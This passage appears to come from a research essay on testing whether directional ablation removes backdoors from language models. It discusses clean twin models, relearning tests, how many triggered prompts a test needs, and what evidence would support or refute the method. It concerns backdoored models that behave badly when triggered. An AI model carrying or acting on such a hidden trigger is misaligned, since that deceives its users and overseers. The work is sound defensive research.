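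Defenders should also apply the edit to a twin, a model with the same training but no poison. *TARE* (2026) uses such twins to separate the damage done by removing a backdoor from the damage done by the repair procedure. In one comparison, the twin lost 1.98 points from the procedure. Removal accounted for only 0.36 more, and that estimate's margin of error includes zero. *TARE* also warns against drawing the defender's clean data from the attacker's pool, a mistake its researchers had made.

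The retraining test also needs the twin. Weight orthogonalisation may leave in place the parts of the model that recognise the trigger and respond to the deleted direction, so further training might only have to reconnect them. Defenders should first retrain on ordinary data, since a backdoor that returns without any triggered examples had not been removed. They can then add a few triggered examples and test whether the edited model learns the backdoor from fewer of them than the twin does. This comparison is necessary because any model can learn a backdoor from triggered examples.

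### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose the planted behaviour doesn't appear on any of 200 triggered prompts. If its true rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015

so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be about 1.5%. An attacker who sent 200 triggered prompts to such a model would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, the defender would need about 3,000 prompts without a single success.

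The success rates that Kim and colleagues report for individual backdoors after NEEDLE are all multiples of 0.5%, as they would be if each backdoor was tested on 200 prompts. If so, a reported rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of 1.5%. The rates of 3.0% for the full method and 5.5% for plain orthogonalisation would then represent 6 and 11 successes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

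More prompts don't help if they are too similar. A defender who tests two hundred rewordings of one question learns little about other topics, where the backdoor may use a different direction. Testing one model many times also doesn't show whether the edit would work on another. If the edit removed the backdoor from five out of five independently trained models, it could still fail on up to 45% of such models at the same confidence level. Defenders who try many layers and subspace sizes should choose among them on one set of prompts and report results on another, because the best of many results will partly reflect luck.

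### What would count for and against ablation?

The evidence for directional ablation would be strong if attack success after the edit stayed near zero at every level of pressure that left the backdoor working in the unedited model. This would have to hold across several models, triggers and behaviours, and the edited model should lose little more ability than the twin does. Ablating random directions shouldn't have the same effect, and the edited model shouldn't relearn the backdoor faster than the twin learns it.

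A backdoor would be strong evidence against ablation if it worked on, say, 90% of triggered prompts, left the model's ordinary performance intact, and survived attempts to re-estimate the subspace and delete larger ones until the deletions ruined the model. As a control, the same edit would have to remove an ordinary backdoor from the same base model.

The defender might also have to delete dozens of directions before ablation works. Whether that counts as success depends on how much ability the model loses and whether the defender has an easier option, such as retraining a public copy of the base model.

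One surviving backdoor would refute the claim that ablation works against every attacker, but no number of failed attacks could prove it.
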